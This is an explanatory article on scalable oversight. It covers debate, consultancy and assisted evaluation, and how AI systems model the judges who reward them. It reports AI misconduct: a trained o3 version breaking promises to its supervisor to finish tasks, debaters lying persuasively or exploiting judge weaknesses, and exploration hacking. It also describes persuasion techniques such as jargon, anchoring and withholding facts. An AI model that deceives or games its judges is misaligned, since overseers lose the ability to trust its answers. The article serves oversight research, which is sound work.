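# How AI systems model the human judge in debate and AI-assisted oversight

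## Debate, consultancy and assisted evaluation

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on tasks the supervisor cannot fully check alone. In most of its methods, a judge reads what AI systems have written about a question and gives a verdict. The judge is a person, or a weaker AI system standing in for one. In training, the verdict sets the AI systems' reward, so a system benefits from predicting what the judge knows, can follow and will accept. It might use that skill to explain the truth in terms the judge understands, or to persuade the judge whether or not its answer is right. The rules of the exchange partly determine which it does.

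### Work that supervisors cannot check

On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, experts with PhDs answer roughly 65% correctly and the leading model of 2026 roughly 94%, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026). An expert who marked that model's answers against their own would often disagree with it, and would usually be wrong when they did. AI coding systems also quickly produce more code than people can check thoroughly, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025). By October 2025, OpenAI's automatic code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day.

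Some tasks can be checked automatically, such as maths problems with numerical answers and programs with tests to pass. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts rewards from such checks among the main drivers of recent AI progress. Creative writing and the design of scientific experiments have no such check, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that AI systems lag in these areas. The reward for these tasks has to come from the judgement of a human expert or another language model. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy, where a supervisor who does not understand the science cannot tell which of two drafts deserves the higher score.

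### A verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a number called the reward, and training makes attempts like the highly rewarded ones more frequent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a language model into an assistant, people score or rank the model's outputs, and a second model trained to predict those judgments supplies the reward. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains the model only to sound truthful.

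A judge's mistakes do more damage when its verdicts are used as training rewards than when they only settle individual questions. Suppose that one argument in twenty contains an appeal to authority that always fools a certain judge. If the verdicts only settle questions, the appeal can make at most one in twenty of them wrong. If they are used as rewards, every argument containing the appeal gets the full reward, so training makes the appeal more common, and by the end it may be in every argument. The harm also depends on the kind of mistake. Elasky and colleagues observe that accepting a wrong answer rewards flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

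Training also changes when the judge is needed. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the method, has AI systems argue during training, but afterwards a system can give its answer without a debate. Nobody then judges individual answers, so the user depends on whatever habits the earlier verdicts produced. Most experiments skip this training and instead ask existing models to play the roles, then count how often the judge gets the answer right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) treats this accuracy as a proxy for how well the verdicts would work as a training signal.

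### Debate

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a traveller who asks where to go on vacation, and the same example can illustrate every scheme in this section. The traveller, who is the judge, knows that Bali is warmer than Alaska but knows nothing about passports. The AI systems know that an ordinary passport would arrive too late for Bali and that an expedited one takes two weeks. Here we assume that two weeks is soon enough, so Bali is the right answer.

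| Scheme | Who picks the answer | What the judge reads | What earns an AI system its reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with assigned sides | The experimenters, one answer per debater | Arguments for both answers | The judge siding with it |
| Proposer and critic | The proposer | An answer and an attack on it | Proposer: acceptance of the answer. Critic: rejection of it |
| Consultancy | The experimenters, at random | Arguments for one answer | The judge believing the assigned answer |
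| Open consultancy | The consultant | Arguments for one answer | The judge believing the chosen answer |
| Assisted evaluation | The AI system under review | An answer and a written critique | Answerer: a good rating for the answer. Critic: a good rating for the critique |

In the original game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same one. They take turns making short statements, then the judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. For example, suppose a traveller is judging a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, but Bob points out that expedited service takes two weeks, and the traveller sides with him. If the debate had stopped one turn earlier, Alice would probably have won by using a true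 statement to support the wrong answer. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Most experiments assign the sides instead. If the debaters could choose, both might argue honestly, and the experiment wouldn't test whether honesty beats a determined liar. So one debater has to defend Alaska whatever it knows about passports. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters write at the same time for three rounds, with at most 150 words a turn, and each sees only the opponent's earlier rounds. Each also has a space for reasoning that neither the judge nor the opponent can read. A debater could use it to work out what the traveller is likely to know about passports before deciding what to say.

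Michael and colleagues give a human judge a larger part. The judge first states a probability for each answer, and the debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge, debater A and debater B then take turns until the judge ends the session. The debaters see the judge's probabilities every round, so they don't have to guess whether the last argument worked. A debater's score is the base-2 logarithm of the final probability on their answer. If the traveller ends at 80% for Bali, Bob scores about −0.32 and Alice about −2.32. Which answer is correct affects a debater's score only through what the judge comes to believe. The judge's score is the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge prolonged the debate.

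A third form of debate is closer to how a developer would train a model, because one side produces the answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) have Alice write a solution and Bob write a critique of it, sometimes followed by a rebuttal from Alice. They then ask a language model judge eight times whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. When Alice proposes Alaska, Bob raises his reward by bringing up the expedited passport. When she proposes Bali, he can still raise his reward only by attacking her answer, and his best attack is that ordinary passports take too long. Elasky and colleagues remove the pressure to attack by letting the critic agree with the proposer, in which case both can win.

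In a halfway form that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues call open debate, one debater picks the answer it prefers and the other has to take the opposite side.

### Consultancy

In consultancy, a single AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge can ask it questions before deciding. In the standard version, the consultant defends a randomly assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person who knows less than the model rates its output and no one points out what is missing.

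Suppose a consultant is assigned to argue that a traveller should go to Alaska rather than Bali. It tells the traveller that a passport for Bali would not arrive in time. The traveller won't hear about expedited service without asking, and even then the consultant may give a misleading answer. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) describes how such a consultant would be trained. The AI system would justify a randomly chosen side, the judge would estimate the probability that this side is correct, and that probability would be the reward. If the traveller says 85% for Alaska, the consultant receives a reward of 0.85.

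His own scheme changes only the first step, letting the consultant pick the side. After training, the user takes the consultant's pick as the answer, without consulting the judge. The pick depends on how far the consultant expects to persuade the judge of each side. If it expects its best case for Alaska to bring the traveller to 85% and its best case for Bali to reach only 70%, it does better by picking Alaska, even if it knows that Bali is right. If the forecasts were reversed, the same incentive would produce the correct answer.

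Assigning sides at random makes the comparison with debate fair, according to one of the researchers behind the earlier consultancy experiments, in the comments under *Open consultancy*. If a consultant chose its own answers and was right 90% of the time, a judge could score 90% by always agreeing, without providing any supervision. The same researcher expects that the AI system would also choose its answer in real debate training, because the reward for winning would feed back into the choice.

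Debate differs from consultancy in having a second speaker and in letting the speakers answer each other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) separates these two differences with double consultancy, in which two AI systems write their arguments independently and the judge reads both sets in random order. Our traveller would learn from one system that passports are slow and from the other that expedited service exists, but neither system would be responding to the other. The baseline for all these comparisons is a judge with no help.

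### Assisted evaluation

In assisted evaluation, the judge rates an AI system's work with help from another AI system, most often a written critique. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained an early critic for summaries. In the vacation example, the answer might be "Go to Alaska, because a passport for Bali would arrive too late." The critic sees the question and the answer, quotes the second half of the sentence and comments that expedited service takes two weeks. The traveller reads the answer and the critique, then gives the answer a lower rating.

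The critic's reward doesn't have to depend on that mark. To train CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, asked contractors to compare several critiques of the same program and rate whether each missed serious problems, whether it invented any, and how good it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and CriticGPT was trained against those predictions. Unlike a debater's reward, CriticGPT's therefore didn't depend on whether the program passed or failed, but it did depend on what the contractors thought of its comments. A critic trained this way could still be rewarded for inventing a problem, such as a warning about a volcano in Bali, if the people rating it couldn't check the claim.

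As their main safeguard, the researchers had contractors plant bugs in the code and describe them, so that the person comparing critiques already knew of at least one real bug.

An assistant can also give less of its own opinion. The fact-checking assistant in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) can show a rater its search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or conclusion. A critic that works well in training may also be a poor one for people to use. Trębacz and colleagues accept false alarms from the automatic checks that supply training rewards, because missing a mistake is worse there. But they tune the reviewer that programmers read to avoid false alarms, because people stop using a tool that raises too many.

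### Making the judge weaker than the AI system

To test any of this, researchers need a judge who is worse at the task than the AI systems are. In 2018 AI systems were mostly worse than people, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters more information than the judge instead of relying on them to reason better. Their debaters saw a whole image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only the few pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. Later studies usually create this information gap with a reading test on science-fiction stories of several thousand words. Only the debaters can read the story, and software marks which of their quotations really occur in it. Because the stories are fiction, the judge can rarely answer from general knowledge.

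In setups with a capability gap, everyone sees the same material, but the judge is less capable. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues use weaker language models to judge stronger ones on mathematics, logic and science questions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues have the smaller Flash Lite judge a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and in some runs they weaken the judge further by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words.

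The traveller faces an information gap if only the AI systems can read the passport office's notice, and a capability gap if the traveller can read it too but cannot work out which of its rules applies. In experiments with an information gap, a judge may do better after a debate simply because the debaters quoted the right passages. A judge who has seen the whole text gains only if the arguments make the answer easier to check. To model the judge, an AI system would need to predict what the judge has not read in the first case, and which steps the judge will fail to follow in the second. The capability gap looks more like the problem that future supervisors will have, though a small language model judging a larger one from the same family is still a long way from a person judging a superhuman system.

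### LLM judges and known answers

Many of these experiments use a language model as the judge (an LLM judge), mostly because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect. The human part of Khan and colleagues' study took annotators more than a thousand hours. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues made about five million calls to language models, and training needs new verdicts at every step. LLM judges tend to favour longer arguments, or whichever comes first, so Khan and colleagues cap the length and show each debate twice with the order swapped. Results from LLM judges therefore apply to people only to the extent that the two make similar mistakes. However, developers may well use last year's model to supervise this year's, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suggest, and then the LLM judge would be the real supervisor.

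Persuasiveness is how often a system gets the judge to rule in its favor, whichever side it argues. Experimenters can measure it without knowing the correct answers. Khan and colleagues have each pair of debaters argue a set of questions, then swap sides and argue them again. The debater that wins more than half the time on average is more persuasive. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the correct answer, so measuring it requires an answer key. The vacation question has no correct answer except the one stipulated above, so it couldn't be used to measure accuracy.

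Researchers get their answer keys from exam-style questions, planted bugs, or careful human checking, and they generally keep them out of training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues use theirs almost entirely for measurement, reasoning that anyone who had correct answers for a real task could train on them directly and wouldn't need a judge. But the tasks that most need these schemes, such as the policy report, have no answer key. The common workaround is sandwiching, in which a non-expert judges with the AI system's help and researchers check whether the verdicts reach the standard of an expert they already trust.

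## What it means for an AI system to model its judge

A model of the judge is whatever an AI system uses to predict the judge's knowledge, understanding or verdict. It must give different predictions for judges who would respond differently, and those predictions must affect what the system writes. If a debater could list everything the traveller knows about passports but argued the same way to every traveller, the list would not count as a model. The predictions don't have to be accurate, and the system doesn't have to reason about the judge the way a person would.

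### Knowledge, understanding and acceptance

A system that can predict what the judge knows can choose which facts are worth stating. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that requires this choice. A persuader tries to get a target to pick one of three policy proposals, each of which affects three things the target may care about, such as public trust in AI. These effects make up nine facts, four of which the target doesn't know. If the target learns two particular facts, it switches to the persuader's proposal, but if it learns all four, it prefers a different one. The persuader therefore has to predict what the target knows and what it values. It also has to withhold some facts, which would be harder in a debate, where an opponent could state them.

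A judge who has all the facts may still be unable to follow the argument. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagreeing about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Both agree that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that Alice is wrong. To win this way, Bob has to predict that the judge can check the step without understanding the terms. He would need a different plan for a judge who can keep track of only three statements at a time in a debate of a hundred.

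Finally, the system may predict what the judge will accept. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a judge can follow every step and still reject the result. A judge can also accept an argument without following it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) lists jargon among the techniques it specifies for debaters, and its example describes a delay as "a downstream scheduling variance caused by two upstream task overruns". In the original debate game, a debater resigns once it expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind, so its prediction also determines when the argument stops.

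Training rewards the system only when the judge accepts its answer. Predicting what the judge knows and can follow helps the system explain things, but training encourages this only as far as it changes verdicts. A system that could predict acceptance directly would not need to model the judge's knowledge or understanding to get the reward.

### Predictors, descriptions and habits

The most explicit model of a judge is a separate program trained on past verdicts, as in RLHF. Irving and colleagues proposed this to save human time, with the predictor judging most debates and people judging a few. They argue that the predictor can be less capable than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Researchers can check the predictor by showing the same debate to it and to a person and comparing their verdicts. During training, the predictor is normally separate from the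 debater and only supplies rewards. The debater can use it to plan only if it has access to the predictor before speaking, as in best-of-n selection. In their experiment with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues gave the debaters access to the judge itself. Before revealing each pixel, a debater simulated 10,000 continuations of the game and checked how the judge would rule on them.

A description of the judge in the prompt can serve the same purpose, though less precisely. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) described a judge to AI systems, in one case as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice, and asked the systems which side of a moral question they would rather defend. The systems tended to choose the side that suited the description over the one they had favoured beforehand. The description was false, since the judge who ruled on the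 debates had instructions to be objective, but it was still a model of the judge because the systems used it to decide what to argue.

The remaining form develops through training, without a separate program or a description of the judge. Rewarding a system for winning verdicts changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and it develops habits that suit the judge who gave the verdicts. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early example. A version of the language model Claude 2 wrote an argument for each of two answers, and each argument's reward was the margin by which the judge favoured its answer over the other. The debater won more often as training went on, although nobody had told it anything about the judge or asked it to predict a verdict.

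### When a habit counts as a model

Suppose a judge slightly prefers arguments with the key sentence in bold. Training could lead a debater to bold the key sentence in every argument, like the appeal to authority in the earlier example, without the debater ever representing the judge's preferences or even the judge's existence. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about reward in general, that a system can reliably do what earns reward without any internal representation of the process that assigns it. By the definition above, the bolding habit is fitted to the judge but isn't a model of the judge.

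One way to tell whether a debater has a model of its judge or only a habit is to change what it believes about the judge. If the debater comes to believe that its next judge finds bold text irritating, it will stop using bold text if it is modelling the judge and continue if it is following a habit. Højmark and colleagues ran this kind of test with graders, the automatic programs that score an AI system's work in training. They trained two copies of the same system on different sets of invented documents describing the grader's preferences, because a capable system might disbelieve preferences stated in the prompt or recognise a test. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while the company's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed.

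The documents need to describe the grader and the leadership as wanting different things. If they described only the grader, a system might infer that everyone else wanted the same thing, and change its behaviour to please those other people. As a check, the researchers also trained systems to please either the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each system had been trained to please.

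They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run without safety training. In one task the system had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to finish the work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%. Rewards alone had apparently made the system much more responsive to its beliefs about the grader. These graders scored code, and it is less certain that rewards from a human judge of arguments would have the same effect.

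Another way to test this is to hide information about the judge and see whether the system asks for it. In the policy game, Moore and colleagues used a target that answered direct questions, volunteered nothing, and changed its choice only when new facts gave it a reason to. o3 won 65% of games when it could see what the target knew and valued, but only 6%, no better than chance, when it had to find out by asking. Human persuaders won 22% with the information visible and 29% with it hidden. When the information was hidden, o3 asked fewer questions than people did and stated about twice as many facts, which suggests that it wasn't adjusting its case to the target.

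Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 relied on associations between cues and responses, whereas people understood beliefs and values as causes of the target's choice. They suggest that o3 may have learned to link saying more with being rewarded, but they also note that poor planning or memory could explain the failure. When people acting out assigned values replaced the artificial target, with the information still hidden, o3 persuaded them in 51% of games, compared with 34% for human persuaders. The samples were small, and the difference was not statistically significant. In these games, o3 asked almost no questions. An AI system can evidently persuade people without finding out what they think, so a high win rate is poor evidence that it models the judge.

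The two studies of o3 are compatible. In both, the system acted on information about its audience when it had some, and in the game it failed to collect what it lacked. Other systems have since done well at planning around known mental states. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), AI systems had to move characters and objects between rooms to give the characters particular beliefs. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only system to outperform the human participants. But the system controlled everything the characters saw, so it never had to ask what they believed. Most debaters can't question the judge, so the skill o3 lacked may matter less in debate than in ordinary conversation.

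The most direct evidence that a system models its judge comes from inside the system. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers weakened the model's internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. A debater that had only a habit of using bold text would have no representation of the judge to weaken.

A habit stays fitted to the judge used in training, so a new judge with different tastes might expose it, while a system with a model of the judge could adapt to the new one. Whether the habit or the model is good or bad for oversight depends on which side it helps.

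### Truth-sensitive and truth-insensitive tailoring

Tailoring is any feature of an argument that is included because it suits the judge, whether it comes from habit or prediction. It is truth-sensitive if it helps the true side more than the false side, and truth-insensitive if it helps both equally. Tailoring that helps the false side more is worse than either.

An older name for this idea is "asymmetric weapon", which Ravid's *Asymmetric Weapons* defines as a weapon that is inherently more powerful for one side of a conflict. The blogger Scott Alexander applied the term to logical debate in his essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. He claimed the advantage only for ideal conditions, which he allowed might never occur. Irving and colleagues apply similar reasoning to judges who favour what they already believe. They expect good debaters to learn to influence this bias, which would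 help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise.

The side-swap test measures whether a technique is truth-sensitive for a particular judge, meaning that it raises the true side's chances of winning more than the false side's. A debater argues for the true answer to a question, once with the technique and once without it, and then does the same for the false answer. In anchoring, another technique from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, the debater picks a fact from its opening statement, such as a missed first deadline, and keeps weighing everything else against it. Anchoring would probably fail the test because both sides of a dispute can usually find a fact to use this way.

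Whether a technique is truth-sensitive can depend on the scheme as well as the technique. In consultancy, telling the traveller a new fact about passports can help the case for either destination. In debate, the same technique becomes truth-sensitive because Alice has an opponent. Bob's fact answers hers, so only his still sways the traveller.

Slater and colleagues' room-moving game is close to a side-swap test, because the same systems used the same moves to give a character a true belief in some tasks and a false one in others. Every system did better with true beliefs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of the odds with a true one. Producing a false belief takes more work, since the system has to control what the character doesn't see. This is some reason to expect that truth has an advantage in debate, although nobody in the game was trying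 to win an argument.

Researchers have also measured truth's advantage for whole debaters and whole schemes. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* compared the judge's accuracy across debates in which the honest and dishonest debaters differed in strength. Accuracy depended heavily on which debater was stronger, though less so after the judge had trained on questions with known answers. If truth had a large advantage, a weak honest debater would beat a strong dishonest one.

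*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) later proposed a measure that works for schemes other than debate. The score is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the true answer after an AI system has argued for it, minus the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the false answer after the system has argued for that instead. If the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A judge who believes every system completely gives a score of zero, even if the systems happen to be honest.

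When two identical debaters write at the same time, swapping their sides doesn't change the transcript the judge sees, so the score gives researchers the same information as judge accuracy. In consultancy, the true and false sides are argued in separate conversations, and a judge might find both convincing. Researchers may then be unable to tell from accuracy alone how well the false side is doing.

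An average over all questions can mislead, however. Suppose a debater praises the judge's good sense whenever the judge already leans its way. If the judge starts out right on three-quarters of the questions, the praise helps the true side three times as often as the false side. The praise would look truth-sensitive on average even though it never corrects a mistake. Running the test separately on the questions that the judge gets wrong unaided would show this.

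### An illustration with numbers

The following figures are invented to illustrate the distinction. They use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 75% chance about 1.1. Log-odds are convenient here because equal changes in opposite directions cancel.

Suppose a judge decides correctly 75% of the time (log-odds of about 1.1) when neither side tailors its arguments to the judge, and tailoring adds 0.8 to the log-odds of whichever side uses it. If both sides of a debate tailor, the two effects cancel and the judge is still right 75% of the time.

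In consultancy, nobody argues the other side. When the consultant argues for a true answer, tailoring raises the log-odds of acceptance from 1.1 to 1.9, so the judge accepts 87% of true answers instead of 75%. When it argues for a false answer, tailoring raises the log-odds from −1.1 to −0.3, so the judge accepts 43% of false answers instead of 25%. If half the assigned answers are true, accuracy is the average of the 87% of true answers accepted and the 57% of false answers rejected, or about 72%. Accuracy drops by only three points, but the judge accepts far more false answers, and in training the consultant would earn a reward for each one. A judge who knew that tailoring adds 0.8 to the log-odds could subtract that amount from every consultant's case and return to 75% accuracy.

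| Log-odds gained by tailoring | Debate: judge accuracy | Consultancy: true answers accepted | Consultancy: false answers accepted | Consultancy: judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side gains | 75% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Both sides gain 0.8 | 75% | 87% | 43% | 72% |
| True side gains 1.2, false side 0.4 | 87% | 91% | 33% | 79% |
| Only the false side gains 0.8 | 57% | 75% | 43% | 66% |

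If tailoring instead helps the true side more, with a gain of 1.2 for the truth and 0.4 for the falsehood, debate accuracy rises to 87% because the judge ends up 0.8 further towards the truth. Consultancy accuracy also rises, to 79%, but the judge accepts a third of false answers, up from a quarter. Without an opponent, the judge accepts more false answers whenever tailoring helps the false side, even if it helps the true side more.

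If only the false side tailors its arguments to the judge, debate accuracy falls to 57%, not much better than chance. This could happen if a developer trained its systems to avoid rhetoric when they were being honest, and the training didn't carry over to when they were being dishonest. Consultancy accuracy is higher, at 66%, because a false side takes part in every debate but in only half of consultancies.

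The experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues produced something like the case where both sides gain equally. It used school maths problems, with the small model GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Consultants were consistently persuasive, but the truth had a smaller advantage in consultancy than when the judge answered without help, and its largest advantage was in debate. On the same measure, equal tailoring in the illustration lowers the truth's advantage from 1.10 to 0.71 in consultancy and leaves it at 1.10 in debate. The experiment used only 100 questions and one weak judge, so it can't show that consultancy generally works this way. The researchers suspect that the judge's conversation with the consultant caused the poor result, since consultancy also did worse than a version in which the judge just read one argument.

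## The argument that the most convincing answer will be the true one

One experiment on school maths problems is weak evidence that the truth has an advantage in debate, but there is also a general argument for it. Irving and colleagues reason that a false answer has a flaw somewhere, that an equally able opponent can find it, and that the judge can recognise it once the debate has narrowed to a small claim. Lying therefore loses, so two debaters who want to win will both look for the most convincing way to tell the truth. If this is right, a debater's model of the judge does no harm, because any argument chosen to convince the judge must also withstand rebuttal by an opponent who can predict the judge equally well.

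The argument's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may be true in some settings and false in others. Each step of the argument also depends on an assumption about the judge.

### False answers have flaws

Suppose someone asks how many prime numbers lie below a trillion. The judge can add and can check whether a number is prime, but has no time to check them all. Alice states a total and separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, either at least one of those counts is also wrong or the judge can see that they don't add up to the total. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half again, and after about 40 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge needs to test only that number to learn who was lying.

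A theorem by Irving and colleagues generalises this. It replaces the judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, the program can only answer questions that are easy to solve. If one AI system supplies an argument, the program can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

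The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points, counterpoints and replies, but a debate follows only one branch of it. If both debaters choose their best move at every turn, the judge can tell from the end of that branch which side the whole tree supports. Similarly, a novice who watches two Go masters can tell who won by counting the score, without understanding the moves.

This works for a human judge only if the judge's view of the whole follows from their view of the parts, as it does for addition. When a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues are less sure that challenging one piece at a time gives the right result. Some false answers may have no flawed step. Suppose each of the next 24 months is equally likely to be good or bad for a shop's sales, and Alice forecasts that all of them will be good. Her forecast for any single month is plausible,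 but the chance of 24 good months is about one in 17 million. Bob might expose her by finding some total that grows implausibly fast, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such evidence always exists.

### An equally able opponent can find the flaw

If Alice were much stronger than Bob, she could tell lies that he couldn't refute. Irving and colleagues keep the two evenly matched through self-play, in which one system trains by arguing against a copy of itself. They also suggest letting each copy read the other's internal activity. Bob would then easily discover an intentional lie, though he would still have to refute it.

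Bob also has to choose a flaw that the judge will accept as a flaw. If Alice's argument contains three mistakes and the judge could follow an explanation of only one, Bob has to raise that one. His ability to refute her therefore depends partly on how well he models the judge.

Training also has to find this style of play and keep it, and Irving and colleagues say no theory guarantees that it will. Both debaters might learn to be honest, then forget how to point out lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while. Developers can sometimes prevent this by having a debater also face opponents saved from earlier in training. The problem would be harder to fix if a system deliberately avoided trying certain behaviour during training so that the behaviour was never rewarded. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls this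 exploration hacking and describes it as a major gap in the case for debate.

### The judge can recognise a small flaw

The theorem suggests that once a judge is competent enough, only the debaters' abilities limit what a debate can settle. Irving and colleagues don't know whether people are that competent. A judge who already believes Alice's false answer may reject Bob's refutation because it rests on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing better judges, training them, combining several verdicts, or using debate only for questions that people are known to judge well.

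The judge also has to follow rules that may feel unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one minor point, and Alice shows the minor one was misleading, the judge should rule for Alice even though the moving point still stands. Otherwise Bob could make more points than Alice has time to answer, and the debate would no longer be decided by a single branch. Where the evidence is cumulative, the debaters can state how confident they are in each point, so that Alice can attack a weak point only if Bob overstated his confidence in it. The judge should also reward a debater who says a question is too hard to answer, but only if the debater successfully defends that claim, because debaters would never answer anything if admitting ignorance always won.

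Irving and colleagues tested the argument on their handwritten digits. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. Accuracy was only 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater could not show the judge a dark patch where an 8 would have been bright. The liars found this weakness in the rules by searching through the judge's reactions.

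Later experiments with people and language models have had more mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) found that debate made human judges more accurate but gave most LLM judges no comparable gain. The researchers also had panels of seven LLM judges discuss each debate after reading it. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct view 16.5% of the time and a wrong view only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they abandoned wrong views more often than correct ones. Carro and colleagues say the same-model result could challenge the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But it is weak evidence about debaters, because these judges were discussing a verdict rather than competing for one. The researchers had also instructed some judges to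 start from a false belief, and those judges may simply have held their view more firmly.

### When both debaters predict the judge perfectly

Two debaters who could predict the judge perfectly would know how every possible debate ends. The result would then depend only on the judge, just as the result between two perfect Go players depends only on the rules. If every false answer had a reply that the judge would accept whatever the liar said next, both debaters would know that reply, and neither would gain by lying. The argument therefore still holds under perfect prediction, as long as the judge meets its assumptions.

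If the judge can't be persuaded of the truth, predicting the judge perfectly makes the outcome worse. For example, Alice and Bob might be AI systems advising a traveller who will never believe that expedited passports exist, whatever the evidence. If Bob predicts the traveller's reaction poorly, he might recommend Bali anyway, and the traveller would at least hear the right answer. If he predicts it perfectly, he will recommend Alaska, Alice will agree, and the traveller will see no disagreement between them. If the experimenters assign the sides, Bob still has to argue for Bali, but he loses every time, and training gradually removes whatever arguments he tried.

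Better predictions of the judge help debaters find the winning answer sooner, but they don't change which answer wins under perfect play. The argument therefore depends on how many false answers a debater could defend to a given judge against every possible reply.

### A formal model of persuasive answers

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, score a debate design by how accurate its most persuasive answer is. A design is "ε-truth promoting" if optimal play always ends with an answer within distance ε of the truth, and "truth promoting" if ε is zero. By default they use the worst case, so a design that works for most questions but fails badly on one gets a bad score.

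"(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?" uses feature debate as its main example. The world is a long list of facts, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for some quantity that depends on them. Both debaters know all the facts. Each states an answer between 0 and 1, and then they take turns revealing one fact each per round for N rounds. They can't lie about a fact, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge starts with correct beliefs about how likely each possible world is, updates on the revealed facts, and ends with an estimate. A debater's reward is the distance from the opponent's answer to that estimate, minus the distance from the debater's own answer to it. Debaters therefore do best by predicting the judge's final estimate, and that answer is true only if the judge's estimate is.

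With enough rounds, the judge does. If the answer depends on at most N facts, either debater can reveal all of them without help, so an N-round debate is truth promoting. If the answer depends on even one fact more, the most persuasive answer can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey give examples of three ways this can happen:

- One side may need to say more than the other. To show that all twenty parts of a machine work, an honest debater has to go through all twenty, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning them.
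- Each new fact may overturn the last. If the question is whether an odd number of parts work, the judge learns nothing until the final part. A judge who expects nearly all parts to be broken will be confident after every turn and change sides whenever someone reveals a working one.
- One side may use up the time by raising unlikely problems that have equally unlikely solutions. Alice's slow passport and Bob's expedited service are such a pair, and if Alice has enough of these problems she can keep Bob busy until the debate ends.

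Experimenters can test whether a debate favors whoever speaks last by running it again with the order reversed, even if they don't know the right answer. Kovařík and Carey conclude that if the outcome changes much, the debate is probably far from promoting truth.

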